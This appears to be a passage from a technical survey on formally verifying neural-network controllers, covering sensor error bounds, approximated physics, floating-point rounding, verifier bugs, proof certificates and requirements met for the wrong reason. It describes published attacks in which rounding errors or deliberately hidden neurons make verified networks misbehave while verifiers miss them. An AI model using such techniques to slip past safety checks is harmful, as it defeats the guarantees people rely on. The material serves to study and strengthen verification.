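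whiRL 2.0 has a simpler version of this loop. The user marks inputs that may not matter, and the tool lets them take any value. If the answer is UNSAT, the property holds for the original system. If the tool gets a spurious counterexample, it goes back to the original query instead of refining the model step by step.

Recordings of the real system can also test a model. Every recorded step should satisfy the transition relation T, and a single step that doesn't refutes the model. For instance, if the vehicle moves from 1 metre to 0.98 metres, D is not 0. However, recordings can't prove a model correct. If the drift exceeded its limit on 1% of steps, independently each time, there would be about a 5% chance that 300 recorded steps included no violation.

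### Errors in what the controller sees

A controller acts on sensor readings, so the model must also cover sensor errors. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) studies an aircraft that taxis along a runway. A network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from camera images, and a formula turns these estimates into a steering command. The aircraft starts on the centre line and must stay within 10 metres of it for 20 seconds.

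Lin and colleagues measured the network's errors on images from a flight simulator and chose bounds that covered a given share of them. They let the errors take their worst values within those bounds at every moment. The aircraft was safe when the bounds covered 99.68% of the measured errors, but unsafe when they covered 99.7%. With different steering settings, it was safe at 99.7% too.

Even if 99.68% of errors lie within the bounds, about one in 300 lies outside them, and the proof does not cover it. If the aircraft used ten images a second and the errors were independent, about half of all 20-second runs would contain at least one such error. The error might do no harm, but the proof does not rule out a failure in those runs.

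Bounds taken from data also assume that the data resemble what the controller will encounter in use. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) points out that this assumption is doubtful for controllers, because feedback changes the data over time. For example, a controller receives different images when the aircraft has drifted to one side than when it is on the centre line.

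In a second study, Lin and colleagues compared their method with an older tool, NNV 2.0, on the same controller for a simulated rover. Each method computed the starting states from which the rover might hit an obstacle. NNV's sets were 1.9 to 3.2 times as large, which means more false alarms, and the ratio grew with the length of the run. For another controller, random testing with 10,000 simulated runs from each starting state missed many of the unsafe states that the worst-case calculation found.

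### Simplified physics and altered networks

Many solvers accept only piecewise-linear formulas, so Hosseini and colleagues replaced the sines and cosines in their cart-pole physics, and Eliyahu and colleagues replaced Aurora's tanh neurons with ReLU.

A proof about such a stand-in also applies to the original if the model allows for the largest possible difference between them. For angles up to 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), for example, θ and sin θ differ by less than 0.0002. A model that replaces sin θ with θ + e, where e can take any value from −0.0002 to 0.0002 at each step, therefore includes every behavior of the original. If the model uses θ alone, its runs differ slightly from the real ones, so a proof or counterexample may not apply to the original.

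Small differences between controllers can add up over many steps. Suppose a tanh controller for the braking vehicle always commands a move within 0.05 metres of the ReLU controller's. In the model, this difference acts like a drift, which could be towards the wall at every step. A vehicle that starts at 1 metre could then be 0.45 metres from the wall after 11 steps, so the proof for the ReLU controller does not show that the tanh controller is safe. The tanh controller may still be safe, but showing this requires a tighter bound on the difference or a direct check of the tanh controller.

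Eliyahu and colleagues give no such bound for Aurora, only the observation that the retrained network earned similar rewards.

Newer tools often make the replacement unnecessary. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN can bound tanh and trigonometric functions directly.

### Exact numbers and rounded ones

Most verifiers use real arithmetic, but a computer stores numbers with a limited number of bits and rounds the result of each operation. The program can therefore behave differently from the model the verifier checked.

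In the braking example without drift, a vehicle that starts at 9 metres is 1 + 8/2ⁿ metres from the wall after n steps, so it never reaches 1 metre. In double precision, the usual 64-bit format, neighbouring numbers just above 1 are 2⁻⁵² apart. The program computes every distance exactly up to step 55, when the vehicle is at 1 + 2⁻⁵². The next distance should be 1 + 2⁻⁵³, which is halfway between 1 and 1 + 2⁻⁵². The standard rule rounds a tie to the number whose last binary digit is 0. Here that number is 1, so in the program the vehicle reaches 1 metre at step 56.

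| Arithmetic | Does the vehicle reach 1 metre? |
|---|---|
| Exact | No |
| Double precision, standard rounding | Yes, at step 56 |
| Single precision (32 bits), standard rounding | Yes, at step 27 |
| Double precision, always rounding up | No, it stays at 1 + 2⁻⁵² forever |

The liveness property ◇(x ≤ 1) is thus false in the exact model but true in the program with standard rounding. If the program always rounds up, the property is false there too, and the program has a lasso that the exact model lacks.

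Some other verdicts are the same with rounding. With the goal x ≤ 1.1, the vehicle arrives at step seven in every row of the table. The safety proof without drift also still holds. The exact next distance is never below 1, and rounding can't take it below 1 because the computer can store 1 exactly.

If the calculation is more complicated, one can treat rounding as a small extra drift. For the braking program in double precision, an allowance of 10⁻¹⁵ metres per step is more than enough. With this allowance, the proof for all time fails, because the drift could eventually carry the vehicle to the wall. But the drift would take about 500 trillion steps to cover half a metre, so the vehicle is safe for any practical length of run.

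### Proofs that rounding defeated

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding can defeat proofs about trained networks. They used MIPVerify, an exact verifier, to prove that small changes to an image would not alter a network's answer. Their attack had three steps:

1. Darken an image until the verifier can only just prove the network's answer robust.
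2. Find a permitted change that almost alters the answer.
3. Add tiny random changes until rounding errors tip the answer over.

Jia and Rinard tried this on 32 images from each of two datasets, with five ways of computing the same network, and succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. One fast method with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of the 82. They warn that proving robustness against slightly larger changes is not guaranteed to solve the problem.

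An attacker who can design the network can make its output depend on the number format or the order of additions. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, hid a neuron that computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. The result is 1 in double precision but 0 in single precision, where 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴. The network uses this difference to detect its number format, and its accuracy drops from 98.11% to 0.11% in the format the attacker chose. Other neurons they hid respond to the order in which the computer adds numbers. With one of these, accuracy on a graphics processor was 0.11% when the program handled images one at a time and 98.11% when it handled them in batches of ten. None of the ten verifier configurations they tested caught either the format-detecting neuron or the hardest of the order-detecting ones.

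Ordinary networks are much less vulnerable. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) examines a robustness checker that uses exact arithmetic and is formally proved correct. For three normally trained image classifiers, the checker gave false guarantees only for image changes of about 4·10⁻⁸ to 2·10⁻⁶, which are far too small to matter. A search of the test images found no false guarantees at the usual sizes. But after Murray modified one network by adding large constants that cancel out in exact arithmetic, the search refuted 24 of that network's 9,549 guarantees.

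Murray calculates how far rounding could move the network's outputs and requires a safety margin larger than that. The Rocq proof assistant has checked the theory, but not the Python program that applies it. These studies all concern single decisions. In a closed loop, rounding errors also affect the controller's later inputs and can build up.

### Checking the program itself

Another approach is to verify the controller's code, including its rounding. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 small C programs, each with a known answer. The programs ranged from single functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters.

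For example, in exact arithmetic the function x/(1 + |x|) never decreases as x grows. In single precision, it is 0.9375 at x = 15 but slightly lower at x = 15.00000286, because the computer rounds the denominator up. A software verifier should find this fault, but a verifier that assumes exact arithmetic would miss it.

On average, the tools gave the right answer for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%, so about a fifth of their verdicts were wrong. They rarely handled more than one layer of a network at a time. Checking the code directly is therefore not yet a practical substitute for network verifiers.

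Jia and Rinard suggest designing the network so that all its weights and intermediate values are multiples of suitable fixed amounts. The program can then remove rounding errors completely, so it matches the model.

### Mistakes in the solver

Verifiers are complicated programs and have bugs. A wrong UNSAT answer is hard to notice, because in most benchmarks nobody knows the right answer unless some tool finds a counterexample. *SoundnessBench* (2024) addresses this problem with networks that contain known counterexamples, hidden so that standard search methods miss them. It revealed bugs in three established verifiers: α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) included a benchmark of this kind, in which the right answer to every query is SAT.

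In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues gave 10 points for a correct answer and took away 150 for a wrong one, so a guess raises the expected score only if it has more than a 15 in 16 chance of being right.

The 2026 competition also required a counterexample's input to meet its limits exactly. Earlier competitions accepted inputs that broke the limits very slightly, so both SAT and UNSAT could count as correct for the same query. In 2026, if the output missed its condition by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool still got its points, but the counterexample did not count as proof that another tool's UNSAT answer was wrong.

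### Proofs that a second program can check

A verifier can also output a proof of an UNSAT answer for a simpler program to check. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes the usual format, a tree in which each branching point splits a neuron into its active and inactive cases. Each branch ends with a list of multipliers that combine the linear constraints into a contradiction.

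The first section used a case split to show that the braking controller never moves the vehicle more than 4 metres in one step. In the active case, the constraints are ½x − ½ > 4 and 9 − x ≥ 0. Multiplying the second by ½ and adding it to the first gives 4 > 4, which is impossible. The certificate for this branch is the multipliers 1 and ½. In the inactive case, the move is 0, so the constraint becomes 0 > 4, which is also impossible. The checker only has to confirm this arithmetic and check that the two cases cover all possibilities.

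Lemmas can shorten a proof. As *PICID* (2025) explains, a lemma uses a fixed rule for the neuron to derive a new bound from an earlier one. Here x ≤ 9 means that the neuron's sum is at most 8. Its output is then at most 8 and the move at most 4, so the proof needs no case split.

For larger networks, the certificate can become enormous. According to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), the certificate's size depends heavily on the number of case splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

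The checker has to be correct too, but it is much simpler than the verifier. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) reports that researchers have built the first certified checker for network proofs, whereas verifying a whole solver would be close to infeasible. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes certificates from Marabou for several piecewise-linear functions. A valid certificate shows that the formula has no solution, but it can't reveal a drift that the formula left out.

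### Thresholds chosen by hand

The verdicts on Aurora depend on limiting delay to at most 1.01 times the minimum, a limit that Eliyahu and colleagues call "fairly ad hoc". A proof under this limit does not cover a connection whose delay is 1.02 times the minimum. A counterexample found under it also violates the requirement when the limit is 1.02, but might be ruled out by a limit of 1.005.

Searching for the threshold at which the verdict changes, as Amir and colleagues did for Aurora, is often more informative. Their published search for the loss level above which Aurora always slows down starts from the assumption that Aurora behaves correctly at the highest level the user allows. If every query finds a violation, the search returns that level untested, so it needs a separate check.

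In the braking example, the vehicle always starts more than 0.9 metres from the wall and, if the brakes hold, stays more than 0.9 metres away. Any safety limit up to 0.9 metres, including the chosen 0.5, therefore gives the same verdict. If a drift continues even when the vehicle is standing still, the vehicle eventually violates every positive limit.

### A requirement met for the wrong reason

A controller can also satisfy a requirement without behaving sensibly. For example, a vehicle that never moves satisfies "stay at least half a metre from the wall" but never reaches its goal.

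The job scheduler DeepRM passed the check that it should start a job when small jobs are waiting and the cluster has room. But Amir and colleagues proved that, at any load, with five identical jobs in the queue, it prefers starting the second job to waiting. Some of the loads in that query may be impossible in practice, but the proof still holds because an over-approximation also covers every possible load.

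Checking only the first requirement would have given a valid proof but missed the scheduler's fault. Checking the opposite situation, in which DeepRM should wait, exposes the fault, and removing the load from the query shows how far the fault extends.
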